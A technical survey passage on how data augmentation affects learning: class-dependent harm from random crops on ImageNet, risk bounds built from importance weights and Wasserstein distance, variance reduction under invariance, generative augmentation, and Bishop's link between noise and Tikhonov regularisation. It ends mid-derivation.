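Suppose "car" and "wheel" have 1,000 training photographs each, every crop of a wheel still shows a wheel, and 10% of the car crops show nothing but a wheel. In one epoch there are about 1,100 pictures of bare wheels, of which 100 carry the label "car". A network that fits Q well assigns "car" a probability of about 9% on such pictures and still answers "wheel". The proportion varies, though, from one kind of picture to another. For a view $x'$, the share of label $t$ under Q is

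$$q(t\mid x') = \frac{\pi_t\, q(x'\mid t)}{\sum_u \pi_u\, q(x'\mid u)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of training examples in class $t$, and $q(x'\mid t)$ is the density of views like $x'$ among that class's views. Wheels with a strip of bodywork above them may be rare among the "wheel" photographs and common among the car crops. Where the car crops outnumber the rest, the best answer under Q is "car", and the network misclassifies genuine wheel photographs of that kind. So the "wheel" class suffers although only the "car" labels were wrong. Stronger crops and a smaller share of wheel photographs both make the problem worse.

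Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that if some augmented views change the true label and a network fits every view with zero loss, the network must differ from the true function, because it has learned the wrong label on those views.

They also estimated how much cropping each class tolerates by showing crops of different sizes to six pretrained ImageNet classifiers. On average, accuracy held up until less than about 30% of the picture was left. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%, and these classes were the same across all six networks. This test measures what networks can recognise, which is only a proxy for whether the label is still correct.

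Overlap between classes also matters when training uses no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to augmented views of the same image. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) links images whose views overlap. At a suitable augmentation strength, 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class, and a simple classifier trained on the features reached 75% accuracy. When the augmentation was too strong, 87.6% of the links joined different classes, and accuracy fell to 29%.

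### Class-dependent harm on ImageNet

Balestriero and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying the minimum crop size from 100% of the image to 8% and averaging 20 training runs per setting. As the minimum shrank, average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Practitioners pick the crop size by average accuracy, so they would choose a small minimum without noticing these losses.

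The crops used in the original training also lowered accuracy on a new task. When the researchers froze the trained network and fitted only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 species, accuracy on one species fell from 70% to 30%.

The share of ImageNet classes that random crops fail to help depends on the network. At 95% confidence, 4.5% of classes showed no gain with ResNet-50, compared with 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Wrong labels can't be the only cause of uneven effects. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at every step, changes neither labels nor images, but it also raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others.

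Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, argue that much of the reported harm comes from the test labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when it shows several objects or two class names mean the same thing. They rescored the networks with corrected labels that list every plausible answer for each picture. For the 50 classes that strong crops hurt most, the accuracy drop shrank from 5% to 1%. The number of classes losing more than 4% fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11%. With the corrected labels, accuracy on "barn spider" is highest with the strongest crops.

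For the most affected classes, Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions that grew with stronger crops.

| Kind of confusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | 53% | Frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | Academic gown and mortarboard |
| Practically the same class | 16% | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | Bath towel and pillow |

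Confusing two classes is harmless only when they are practically identical. A network that separates "sunglass" from "sunglasses" better than chance has learned quirks of how people collected and labelled the photographs, so losing that skill does no harm. But calling a lone mortarboard an academic gown is a real mistake, and training on crops that keep the original image's label would teach a network this kind of mistake. Colour jitter, which randomly changes properties such as brightness and hue, gave a similar result, often for pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture.

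The reply therefore reduces the harm without removing it. Class size also mattered, as one would expect from the formula for $q(t\mid x')$. Of the 104 ImageNet classes with fewer training pictures than the rest, 21% were among the most affected.

### When the labels are already noisy

Real datasets contain wrong labels before anyone augments them. If a share $\eta$ of labels is wrong and a share $\rho$ of the views of correctly labelled examples loses its object, the share of wrong labels in Q is about

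$$\eta + (1-\eta)\rho$$

leaving aside the rare view that happens to fit a wrong label. With 5% wrong labels and 10% bad views, it is 14.5%.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, use a sum of this form in one proof but have a much broader aim. They conclude that the risks of augmentation under label noise may outweigh the benefits. They let wrong labels depend in any way on the input and the true label, and training draws a fresh view each time. For their first results, they assume that the examples divide into clean and noisy ones, with at most half noisy, and that the loss is convex, so that gradient steps can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

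Under these assumptions, they bound how far the loss after $K$ gradient steps can exceed the best loss achievable on clean data. Without augmentation, the bound is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} + \eta\,\sigma\,\Delta_t$$

where $\sigma$ limits how steeply the loss can change and $\Delta_t$ is the average size of a label error. Augmentation adds a term $\sigma\Delta_x$, in which $\Delta_x$ is the average distance between an input and its view. For a fixed permitted excess, this leaves less room for label noise.

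The added term makes the upper bound larger, but that doesn't show that the loss is larger. Distance is also a poor measure of harm. Mirroring a photograph changes most of its pixel values, so $\Delta_x$ is large, yet the label stays correct. The proof also needs the loss to change by at most $\sigma$ times the distance the input moves, but the stated assumption limits only how much the loss changes with the prediction. Deep networks also don't satisfy the convexity assumption.

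Two further theorems are meant to identify when augmentation increases the error caused by noisy labels, but neither succeeds. One compares $\Delta_x$ with a margin, the distance an input must move before the prediction fails. Its proof uses Markov's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the probability of a large move, but treats that bound as the probability itself. If every input moved by slightly less than the margin, the ratio of $\Delta_x$ to the margin would be almost 1, but no prediction would fail.

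The other theorem concerns models whose outputs lie between 0 and $v$. It applies when the difference between two average distances between models exceeds a threshold. This condition can never hold, because the threshold is always at least $2v$, while each distance, and therefore the difference, is at most $v$.

Zheng and Teng ran no experiments but set out to explain earlier ones by Pereira and colleagues. In those experiments, well-chosen augmentation substantially improved accuracy with as many as 80% of the training labels wrong, provided the errors did not depend on the picture's content. When the errors did depend on content, the improvement was small, and sometimes accuracy fell. Zheng and Teng's analysis shows that their guarantees get weaker with augmentation, which is compatible with accuracy rising or falling.

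### Class-specific strengths and softened labels

When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that crops had harmed, accuracy on those classes fell just as before. They suggested that augmenting most of the data biases the network as a whole.

Kirichenko and colleagues have a simpler explanation. As the example of the car and the wheel shows, protecting "wheel" requires cropping "car" more gently. They found the classes that the network wrongly predicted most often because of strong crops, and gave each one the crop size that minimised its total number of mistakes. All other classes kept the strongest crops. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet.

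| Cropping policy | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Milder crops for the 50 classes most often predicted wrongly | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Exempting the harmed classes made their accuracy much worse, probably because every tight close-up of a wheel then came from a car photograph and carried the label "car". Using milder crops for classes like "car" recovered 2.4 points on the harmed classes and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1. Uniformly mild crops recovered more than twice as much but lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 points. The policy was set using mistakes on the same ImageNet validation pictures used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be slightly overstated. *Understanding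 and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead treats training as a game between two players. On five datasets, its method reduced how much augmentation widened the spread of accuracies across classes.

Another option is to use the label only for the original and penalise differences between the network's features for the original and its transformed copy. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* analyses this for linear regression with a disturbance modelled on colour jitter, which alters inputs that affect the target. Training on copied labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove. With a penalty of the right finite strength, the error shrinks to zero as the data grows, because the network is never trained on a wrong label. An infinitely strong penalty would force exact invariance, which makes sense only if the transformation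 leaves the target unchanged.

The most direct correction is to change the label along with the input, which gives up target preservation. The ideal target for a view is $p(t\mid\tau(x))$, so a crop showing mostly wheel and a little bodywork might get "0.7 wheel, 0.3 car". These probabilities are unknown, and label smoothing is a poor substitute because it softens the label of a full photograph as much as that of an 8% crop. Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, and the confusions still appeared.

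Mixup and related methods change the target along with the input, but *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) finds that they also improve performance on some classes and reduce it on others. On CIFAR-100, mixup tended to increase confusion between classes in the same broader group.

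## How augmentation narrows the risk gap and what bias it adds

Augmentation helps if the average loss over Q estimates the expected risk better than the average loss over the original training set does. Training minimises the average over Q, which would equal the expected risk if Q were P. Kukačka and colleagues therefore argue that the more Q resembles P, the closer this average is to the expected risk, so augmentation narrows the gap by imitating P. The argument also assumes that Q resembles P more than the training set does, which depends on the transformations and on how resemblance is defined.

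### The importance weight

To connect the two averages, Kukačka and colleagues multiply and divide the expected risk by the density of Q:

$$R(f)=\iint \ell\big(f(x),t\big)\,\frac{p(x,t)}{q(x,t)}\,q(x,t)\,dt\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim Q}\left[\ell\big(f(x),t\big)\,\frac{p(x,t)}{q(x,t)}\right]$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the importance weight, which corrects for examples that are more or less common under Q than under P. Suppose night photographs make up 20% of P but only 5% of Q, and a model has an average loss of 0.5 on them and 0.1 on the rest. Its average loss over Q is 0.12, while its expected risk is 0.18. Weighting night photographs by 4 and the others by about 0.84 raises the average over Q to 0.18. Training with augmentation omits these weights, so the augmented risk equals the expected risk for every model only if all the weights are 1.

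The formula works only if Q covers P, meaning that $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is, and this is rarely true. With random flips, Q contains only $2n$ images. Every other image has zero density under Q, and no weight can make up for examples that Q never produces. Random rotations by any angle don't help much, because they turn each training image into a curve, and $n$ curves have zero volume in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images.

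Gaussian noise is an exception because it gives every possible image some density, but the resulting weights are useless in practice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and two photographs typically differ by 0.18 per pixel, the Euclidean distance between them is about 10. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the density centered on one photograph is $e^{5000}$ times smaller at the other. So the importance weight explains what a perfect Q would achieve, but it can't be used to measure how good an actual Q is.

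### Two ways to measure the distance

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|$$

If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, the average losses of any model over P and Q differ by at most $M\,d_{TV}(P,Q)$. The set of all views that the training images can produce has probability 1 under Q. Under P its probability is practically 0, because a new photograph almost never matches a view pixel for pixel. The total variation distance is therefore practically 1, and the bound is about $M$, which adds nothing to the assumption that the loss is at most $M$. The bare training set is just as far from P, so by this measure augmentation brings the training distribution no closer to P.

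The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$, which Zheng and Teng use alongside other measures, takes account of how far apart the examples are. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the loss of a model changes by at most $L$ times the distance that an example moves, the loss is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and

$$|R(f)-\hat{R}_Q(f)|\le L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

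because moving every example along the cheapest route changes the average loss by at most $L$ times the average move.

Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, $x$ and $-x$ have the same target, and the two training examples are at 0.25 and 0.75. Matching P requires moving half of their probability to the negative numbers, and $W_1$ is about 0.53. Random sign flips give Q four equally likely points, at ±0.25 and ±0.75, and reduce $W_1$ to 0.125. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases.

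This makes the argument valid in principle, but the guarantee is often weak. A deep network's loss can change steeply with its input, which makes $L$ large, and the zero-one loss is discontinuous, so it has no finite $L$. When inputs have many dimensions, the distance between a sample and its source distribution also shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

As with the unaugmented training set, the two averages have to be close for every function that training can reach, not just for one model fixed in advance. A lookup table that stores every view has an augmented risk of 0 and still labels new photographs "ship". The Wasserstein bound holds for all functions with the same $L$, and it excludes the table because the table's output changes abruptly between nearby inputs. However, ordinary training doesn't limit $L$.

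Augmentation makes memorising harder. The two-layer construction of Zhang and colleagues can fit any labels on the 8.1 million views of CIFAR-10 with about 16.2 million weights, compared with about 0.1 million for the original images. Networks of that size are common, so memorising the views is still possible.

### A shift term and a sampling term

Two different things separate Q from P: the transformations may change the population, and the training set is only a sample. The transformed population $P_\tau$ lies between the two. Writing $R_\tau(f)$ for a model's average loss over $P_\tau$,

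$$R(f)-\hat{R}_Q(f)=\underbrace{R(f)-R_\tau(f)}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{R_\tau(f)-\hat{R}_Q(f)}_{\text{sampling}}$$

More training data shrinks the sampling term. It does nothing to the shift term, which depends only on the model, the transformations and P.

Suppose a network's error rate is 6% on new photographs, 9% on transformed new photographs and 7% on the views it trained on. The shift term is 6 − 9 = −3 points and the sampling term is 9 − 7 = +2, so the network does better on new photographs than on its training views, as is common with strong augmentation. The risk gap compares new photographs with the unaltered training images. If the network's error on the unaltered images is 2%, the gap is still 4 points.

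$P_\tau$ often covers P well, unlike Q. Zheng and Teng assume that their transformed distribution has positive density wherever the original does, but many augmentations guarantee this. If a transformation leaves the input unchanged with probability $a$, at least a share $a$ of $P_\tau$ is a copy of P, so no importance weight between P and $P_\tau$ exceeds $1/a$, which is 2 for the coin-toss flip.

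Q can depart from P in three ways. First, all its views cluster around the same $n$ photographs, and the sampling term measures this departure. Second, some views are unrealistic. Kukačka and colleagues give the example of elastic distortion, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, and judge that the benefit of more data often outweighs this bias. Third, Q may contain realistic images in the wrong proportions. If half of the views are darkened but only one photograph in twenty was taken at night, Q may have too many dark images even if each one is plausible. Unrealistic views and wrong proportions both contribute to the shift term.

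Kukačka and colleagues distinguish the true distribution from an ideal training set, and point out that practitioners often deliberately repeat examples of a rare class or drop examples of a common one. This can make Q less realistic but the model better. Suppose 5% of scans show a disease, and we balance Q so that half of its scans do. Training on this Q is equivalent to training on P with each error on a diseased scan counted 19 times as heavily as an error on a healthy one.

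A faint shadow that indicates disease in 10% of cases under P indicates it in 68% of cases under Q, so the network learns to flag it. Nine out of ten such flags will be wrong under P, and the network's error rate over P will rise, but it will miss fewer patients with the disease. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the plain average loss over P is the wrong thing to minimise, and a Q that matched P exactly would be a worse choice.

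### Averaging over an orbit reduces variance

When the transformations leave the population unchanged ($P_\tau=P$), the shift term is zero for every model. Chen and colleagues call this exact invariance and prove that augmentation then reduces the noise in the sampling term.

Let $h$ be any function of an example, such as the loss of one fixed model, and let $\bar{h}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[h(\tau_\theta(x))]$ be its average over the views of $x$. Draw $X$ from P and $\theta$ independently from $p(\theta)$. By assumption the view $\tau_\theta(X)$ has the same distribution as $X$, so $h(\tau_\theta(X))$ has the same mean and variance as $h(X)$. The equality of means gives $\mathbb{E}[\bar{h}(X)]=\mathbb{E}[h(X)]$. The law of total variance splits the variance of $h(\tau_\theta(X))$ into a part between examples and a part between views of the same example:

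$$\mathrm{Var}[h(X)]=\mathrm{Var}[\bar{h}(X)]+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta[h(\tau_\theta(X))]\big]$$

Averaging over views keeps the mean, and it never raises the variance because the last term cannot be negative. The proof does not require the transformations to be reversible, so it covers random crops that leave the population distribution unchanged. It does not cover Gaussian noise, which always spreads the inputs out and so changes that distribution.

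If a photograph has a loss of 0.1 and its mirror image has a loss of 0.7, the variance between the two views is 0.09. If that is typical and the loss has a variance of 0.25 over all photographs, averaging the loss over each photograph's two views reduces the variance to 0.16. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of the average loss falls from 0.0158 to 0.0126.

A model that is already invariant has the same loss on every view, so averaging leaves its loss unchanged but changes how it compares with other models. A model that happens to fit the 1,000 originals because of some quirk of their orientation loses its advantage once the mirror images count too, so training is less likely to choose it.

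The same identity holds for gradients, so each training step depends less on which $n$ examples are in the training set. Chen and colleagues calculate the exact gain in the classical setting, where the number of weights is fixed and the number of examples grows. The variance of the learned weights falls more when the gradient varies more between views of the same example. In a simulation of a two-layer network on inputs of $d$ numbers, with transformations that circularly shift the numbers, efficiency rose by a factor of about $d/2$. When $d = 100$, that would be equivalent to having 50 times as much data. Deep networks usually have more weights than examples, so they are far from this setting.

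For a model chosen by training, we again need a guarantee that covers all candidates. Chen and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure chance: give each example a random sign, +1 or −1, and see how closely the losses of the best-suited model can line up with the signs. For losses between 0 and 1, the excess of the trained model's expected risk over the lowest possible is at most

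$$2\mathcal{R}_n+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $\mathcal{R}_n$ is the complexity. Augmentation replaces each loss by its average over views. The complexity cannot rise, because the best alignment of an average is never better than the average of the best alignments.

The theorem compares two upper bounds, and for large networks both are uninformative. A network that can fit any labels on $n$ images can also produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on them, so its complexity is about 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1. If it can also memorise every view, augmentation leaves its complexity unchanged. The theorem is informative only for families of models that cannot memorise every view.

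### Sign flips with a slightly wrong symmetry

Suppose we want to estimate the mean of $x+x^2$, which is 1, from $n$ draws of $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance per draw is 3, of which 1 comes from $x$ and 2 from $x^2$. The distribution is symmetric, so flipping the sign of $x$ leaves it unchanged. For each draw, averaging $x+x^2$ over both signs of $x$ gives $x^2$, which has the same mean and a variance of 2, so this augmentation reduces the variance and adds no bias. The reduction of 1 equals the variance between the two values being averaged, $x+x^2$ and $-x+x^2$, averaged over draws.

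Now let $x$ come from $N(0.1,1)$, so the distribution is no longer exactly symmetric about 0. The true mean of $x+x^2$ is $0.1+0.01+1=1.11$. With flips we estimate the mean of $x^2$, which is 1.01, so the estimate is too low by 0.1 on average, however many draws we take. The variance per draw is 3.44 without flips and 2.04 with them. The expected squared error is the variance of the estimate plus the squared bias, which is $3.44/n$ without flips and $2.04/n+0.01$ with them. The two are equal when $1.40/n=0.01$, or $n=140$.

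| Draws | Squared error without flips | Squared error with flips | Unflipped draws that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.214 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.0344 | 0.0304 | 113 |
| 140 | 0.0246 | 0.0246 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0120 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0102 | 337 |

Below 140 draws the flips help, and above it they hurt. No number of flipped draws is ever worth more than 344 unflipped ones.

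Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, when the transformations change the population, the bias in the mean of $h$ is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between $h(\tau_\theta(X))$ and $h(X)$, averaged over $\theta$. In the sign-flip example the bias equals this bound, 0.1, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Augmentation still reduces variance, up to an error that grows with the same distance.

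We can also flip with a probability $s$ other than one half. The bias is then $0.2s$, and the best $s$ balances it against the variance. At 140 draws the best $s$ is 25%, which gives a squared error of 0.0203, lower than never flipping or flipping half of the time. At 1,000 draws it is about 5%. The best $s$ shrinks as data accumulate but never reaches zero, because a little flipping lowers the variance in proportion to $s$, while the squared bias grows in proportion to $s^2$.

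Cubuk and colleagues found the opposite with RandAugment, where larger training sets worked best with stronger augmentation. A sample mean cannot memorise its data or learn from the images, so the example probably leaves out what makes strong distortion harmful to a network trained on few images. It does capture the effect of a wrong symmetry, which more data cannot remove.

### How many examples a view is worth

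*RoboAug* (2026), which augments recorded demonstrations for training robots, writes out the usual bound with every augmented view counted as a training example, but labels it an idealised comparison. The augmented samples share their content and action labels with the source demonstrations, so the total is larger than the effective number of independent samples. The evidence for the method's benefit is experimental.

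Zheng and Teng take the strictest position, that transforming the same example again never produces a new independent draw, so a dataset of $n$ examples still has $n$ independent draws after augmentation. Their analysis requires only that views of different examples are independent, which holds when training draws a fresh $\theta$ for each.

Both are right about independence, but the number of independent draws is only half of the matter. The variance of what each draw contributes also counts, and averaging over views can reduce it. Suppose the transformations leave P unchanged, each image has $k$ equally likely views, and a model's losses on any two views of the same image have correlation $\rho$. The average loss over all $nk$ views is then as precise as an average over

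$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent examples. CIFAR-10 with crops and flips has $n=50{,}000$ and $k=162$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the 8.1 million views are worth about 55,500 examples. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 99,400. Extra views soon stop helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $n/\rho$.

The correlation depends on the model and the quantity being estimated as well as on the images. Suppose $x$ is drawn from $N(0,1)$ and augmented with sign flips. For estimating the mean of $x+x^2$, $n$ draws with their flips are as accurate as $1.5n$ independent draws. For the mean of $x^2$, they are only as accurate as $n$ draws, since both views give the same value. For the mean of $x$, a single draw and its flip average to exactly 0, the correct answer, which would otherwise take infinitely many draws. Any claim that augmentation multiplies the data by some factor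 therefore has to specify the model and the task, and for trained networks the factor has to come from experiments that measure the exchange rate between augmented and new data.

### A bound with three terms

The results for exact invariance leave out the shift. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, bound the whole difference between the expected risk and the loss on the augmented training set. They apply the same random set $E$ of $k$ transformations to each of the $n$ examples. This adds a third source of error, besides shift and sampling, because $k$ views only approximate the average over all possible views.

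The bound uses two quantities from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,P_\tau)$ is the average, over P, of the logarithm of the importance weight $p/p_\tau$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The mutual information $I(S;W)$ measures how much the learned weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$. It is zero for a network that ignores its data and large for one that memorises them. On average over training sets, transformations and training runs, the difference is at most

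$$c\left(\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,P_\tau)}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(S;W)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(E;W\mid z_i)}{k}}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1/2 if the loss is an error rate, and $I(E;W\mid z_i)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the particular transformations, given the training example $z_i$. Without augmentation, the divergence and the last term vanish, which leaves an older bound. If training uses every possible transformation, only the last term vanishes.

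The bound is cautious. For images whose mirror images never occur, flipping each with probability 1/2 gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, and the shift term alone allows a difference of 0.59 in error rate. A network that reads mirrored images as well as normal ones has no shift, but the divergence doesn't depend on the network, so the bound must cover the worst one. When there are finitely many possible networks, Bouyahia and colleagues replace $I(S;W)$ with the logarithm of the number of networks. For the small Inception on CIFAR-10, this gives a sampling term of about 19, the same useless margin as before. With 162 possible transformations and 200 draws, the term for the finite number of views is at most 0.11.

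They also relate the terms to one geometric quantity, the group diameter, which is the largest average distance that the transformations move any input:

$$\Delta=\sup_z\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[d(z,\tau_\theta(z))\big]$$

A small diameter keeps $P_\tau$ near P but lets the network learn a lot about individual examples. A large diameter blurs the examples together, so the weights hold less information about each one, but it also shifts $P_\tau$ further from P and increases dependence on the particular transformations drawn. On this account, moderate augmentation should work best.

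Bouyahia and colleagues bound the shift in terms of the diameter $\Delta$, but they give no such formula for the information about individual examples. They prove that the divergence is at most $L_p\Delta/b$, where $L_p$ limits how fast the density of $P$ changes within an orbit and $b$ is a lower limit on the density of $P_\tau$. The factor $L_p$ matters as much as $\Delta$. For mirrored photographs, $\Delta$ is large, but the density changes little because they are about as common as the originals. Bouyahia and colleagues also prove that averaging over views cannot increase the information about individual examples, but only when $P_\tau=P$, in which case there is no shift.

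Their own worked example doesn't show augmentation helping either. It estimates the mean of a normal distribution after adding Gaussian noise to the data. With 100 one-dimensional examples, 10 noise draws for each, noise with the same spread as the data and no other randomness in the learner, augmentation raises the shift term from 0 to 0.44 and the term for the particular noise draws from 0 to 0.31, in units of $c$. The term for the examples barely changes, from 0.1003 to 0.1002. The total is lowest without augmentation, as expected, since adding noise cannot help to estimate a mean.

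The experiments used convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in the same format. The transformations rotated and shifted the images, and a single setting controlled the strength of both. At strength 1, the rotation could reach 10 degrees and the shift could reach the full width of the image. A classifier trained to tell original from augmented images provided an estimate of the divergence, and another network estimated the mutual information.

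Bouyahia and colleagues report that the estimated bound followed the measured gap closely and rose consistently with augmentation strength. The divergence made up most of the bound, while the information terms stayed roughly stable. The researchers also write that moderate augmentation reduced the information terms and tightened the bound, which is hard to reconcile with a bound that rises throughout. The tests support the claim that stronger transformations shift the distribution further, but they are weak evidence for the benefit in the trade-off.

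### Drawing Q from a learned generator

Flips and crops build Q from hand-written rules, but a generative model can learn a distribution from the training set and produce new images. Kua and Song (2026) tested this in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, using generators trained only on the classifier's own training set. Each generator receives a class and produces an image for it. This is not target-preserving augmentation, because the new image has no original whose label it could keep.

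They compared four generators. One is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into short codes and decodes random codes into new images, usually blurry ones. The other three turn random noise into an image step by step. As a baseline, they added the same number of transformed copies of real images, made once before training. In every run, they also applied the classifier's usual augmentation to each image as it loaded. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one added image per real one, averaged over three runs.

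| Classifier | No added images | VAE images | Images from the three step-by-step generators | Transformed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9% | 93.4% | 94.3–94.5% | 95.1% |
| Swin-T | 87.7% | 87.6% | 90.3–90.6% | 89.7% |
| ViT | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.7–89.1% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5% | 82.6% | 86.3–86.9% | 85.8% |

ResNet-18, the best classifier before augmentation, got worse with every generator and slightly better with transformed copies. The three weaker classifiers improved with both, and more with the step-by-step generators. A strong classifier has less room to improve because, as Kua and Song point out, no classifier can gain more than its excess risk, the amount by which its expected risk exceeds the lowest its model family can reach.

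Part of the gain comes from longer training, because the number of epochs was fixed and adding eight images per real one meant nine times as many gradient steps. With that many images from one of the step-by-step generators, ViT reached 93.3%. Across the study, transformed copies also reached most of the largest gains with the same number of steps.

Kua and Song derive a bound for training with $\alpha$ generated images per real one, where the generated images follow a distribution $G$. The generated images add $\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}M\,d_{TV}(P,G)$ to the bound, but they also shrink its sample-size term as if all $(1+\alpha)n$ images were independent samples. A separate term accounts for the generated images' dependence on the training set.

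They could not compute the total variation distance but could bound it from below. If a classifier's error rate is 3 percentage points higher on generated images than on real test images, the distance is at least 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference in error rate was 0.77 for the VAE and between 0.03 and 0.10 for the other three generators. Generators with larger differences tended to help less on five of the six datasets.

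Ignoring constants, however, adding one generated image per real one to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images lowers the sample-size term by only about 0.002 at 95% confidence, while even the best generator adds at least 0.03 to the bound. Those two terms imply that generated images should never help, yet ViT gained more than three points. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to interpret the direction of the results, not to predict gains.

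Distance from P was evidently a poor guide to accuracy on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one of seven classes makes up 67% of the examples. The added images were spread evenly over the classes, which alone puts their distribution more than 0.5 from P in total variation. Accuracy on the unbalanced test set still rose for all four classifiers when transformed copies were added, for example from 77.3% to 79.8% for Swin-T with eight added images per real one.

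A generator trained only on the classifier's data has no information about P beyond what is in those data and its own design. Kua and Song note that they cannot separate the value of restating the training set from the value of the generator's built-in assumptions about images. Flipping images adds the outside knowledge that mirrored objects keep their class, which holds regardless of dataset size.

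The generators, by contrast, got worse as data became scarce. On CIFAR-100, the lower limit on the distance for one of them rose from 0.17 with the full training set to 0.50 with a fifth of it, though the generators also trained for fewer steps on the smaller sets, which may explain part of the rise. With a fifth of the data, ResNet-18 scored 51.1% when trained on real images alone, 55.6% with transformed copies, and between 49.0% and 55.4% with the four generators.

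## Augmentation as a penalty on the learned function

The training objective under augmentation can be written as a loss on fixed inputs plus a penalty on functions whose output varies when the input is transformed. This form is exact in some cases and approximate in others. The penalty shows which functions augmentation discourages, and so where its bias comes from.

### Gaussian noise in linear regression

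Take a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with the squared loss, and add random noise $\xi$ to the input. Each component of $\xi$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the components are uncorrelated. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-t)^2+2(w\cdot x-t)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\xi]+\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\xi)^2\big]$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero, and the last term is the variance of $w\cdot\xi$, which is $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. Averaged over the training set,

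$$\hat{R}_Q(f)=\hat{R}(f)+\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The added term is the ridge regression penalty, which discourages large weights. The derivation uses only the mean and variances of the noise, so it holds for noise of any size, Gaussian or not.

Suppose the only training example is $x=(1,1)$ with target 2. The weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(11,-9)$ all fit it exactly, so they have the same empirical risk. With $\sigma=0.1$, their penalties are 0.02, 0.04 and 2.02. The third solution's large weights cancel on the training input but not on nearby inputs. On the input $(1.1, 0.9)$, the three models output 2, 2.2 and 4.

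The penalty also biases the learned weights. With a single input whose mean square is 1, a true slope of 2 and $\sigma=0.5$, the learned slope tends to $2/(1+0.25)=1.6$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. More data does not remove the bias, because fresh noise on every example adds $n\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the summed loss, which grows in proportion to $n$. A ridge penalty of fixed total size has less effect as $n$ grows. The bias is the simplest case of the shift term in the previous section.

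### Bishop's expansion for a network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to networks by assuming that the noise is small. (Tikhonov regularisation is a family of penalties on a function or its derivatives, and ridge is the simplest member.) For small $\xi$, a Taylor expansion approximates the output by

$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\xi\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\xi^\top H\,\xi$$

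where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each input number, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Squaring the error, averaging over the noise and keeping terms up to $\sigma^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-t)^2\big]\approx(f-t)^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2+\sigma^2(f-t)\,\Delta f$$

where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$. For a linear model $\nabla f=w$ and $\Delta f=0$, which is the ridge result again.

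Bishop's printed formula gives the last term half this weight, which appears to be a slip. It is easy to check with $f(x)=x^2$, where the exact average is

$$(x^2-t)^2+4x^2\sigma^2+2(x^2-t)\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$$

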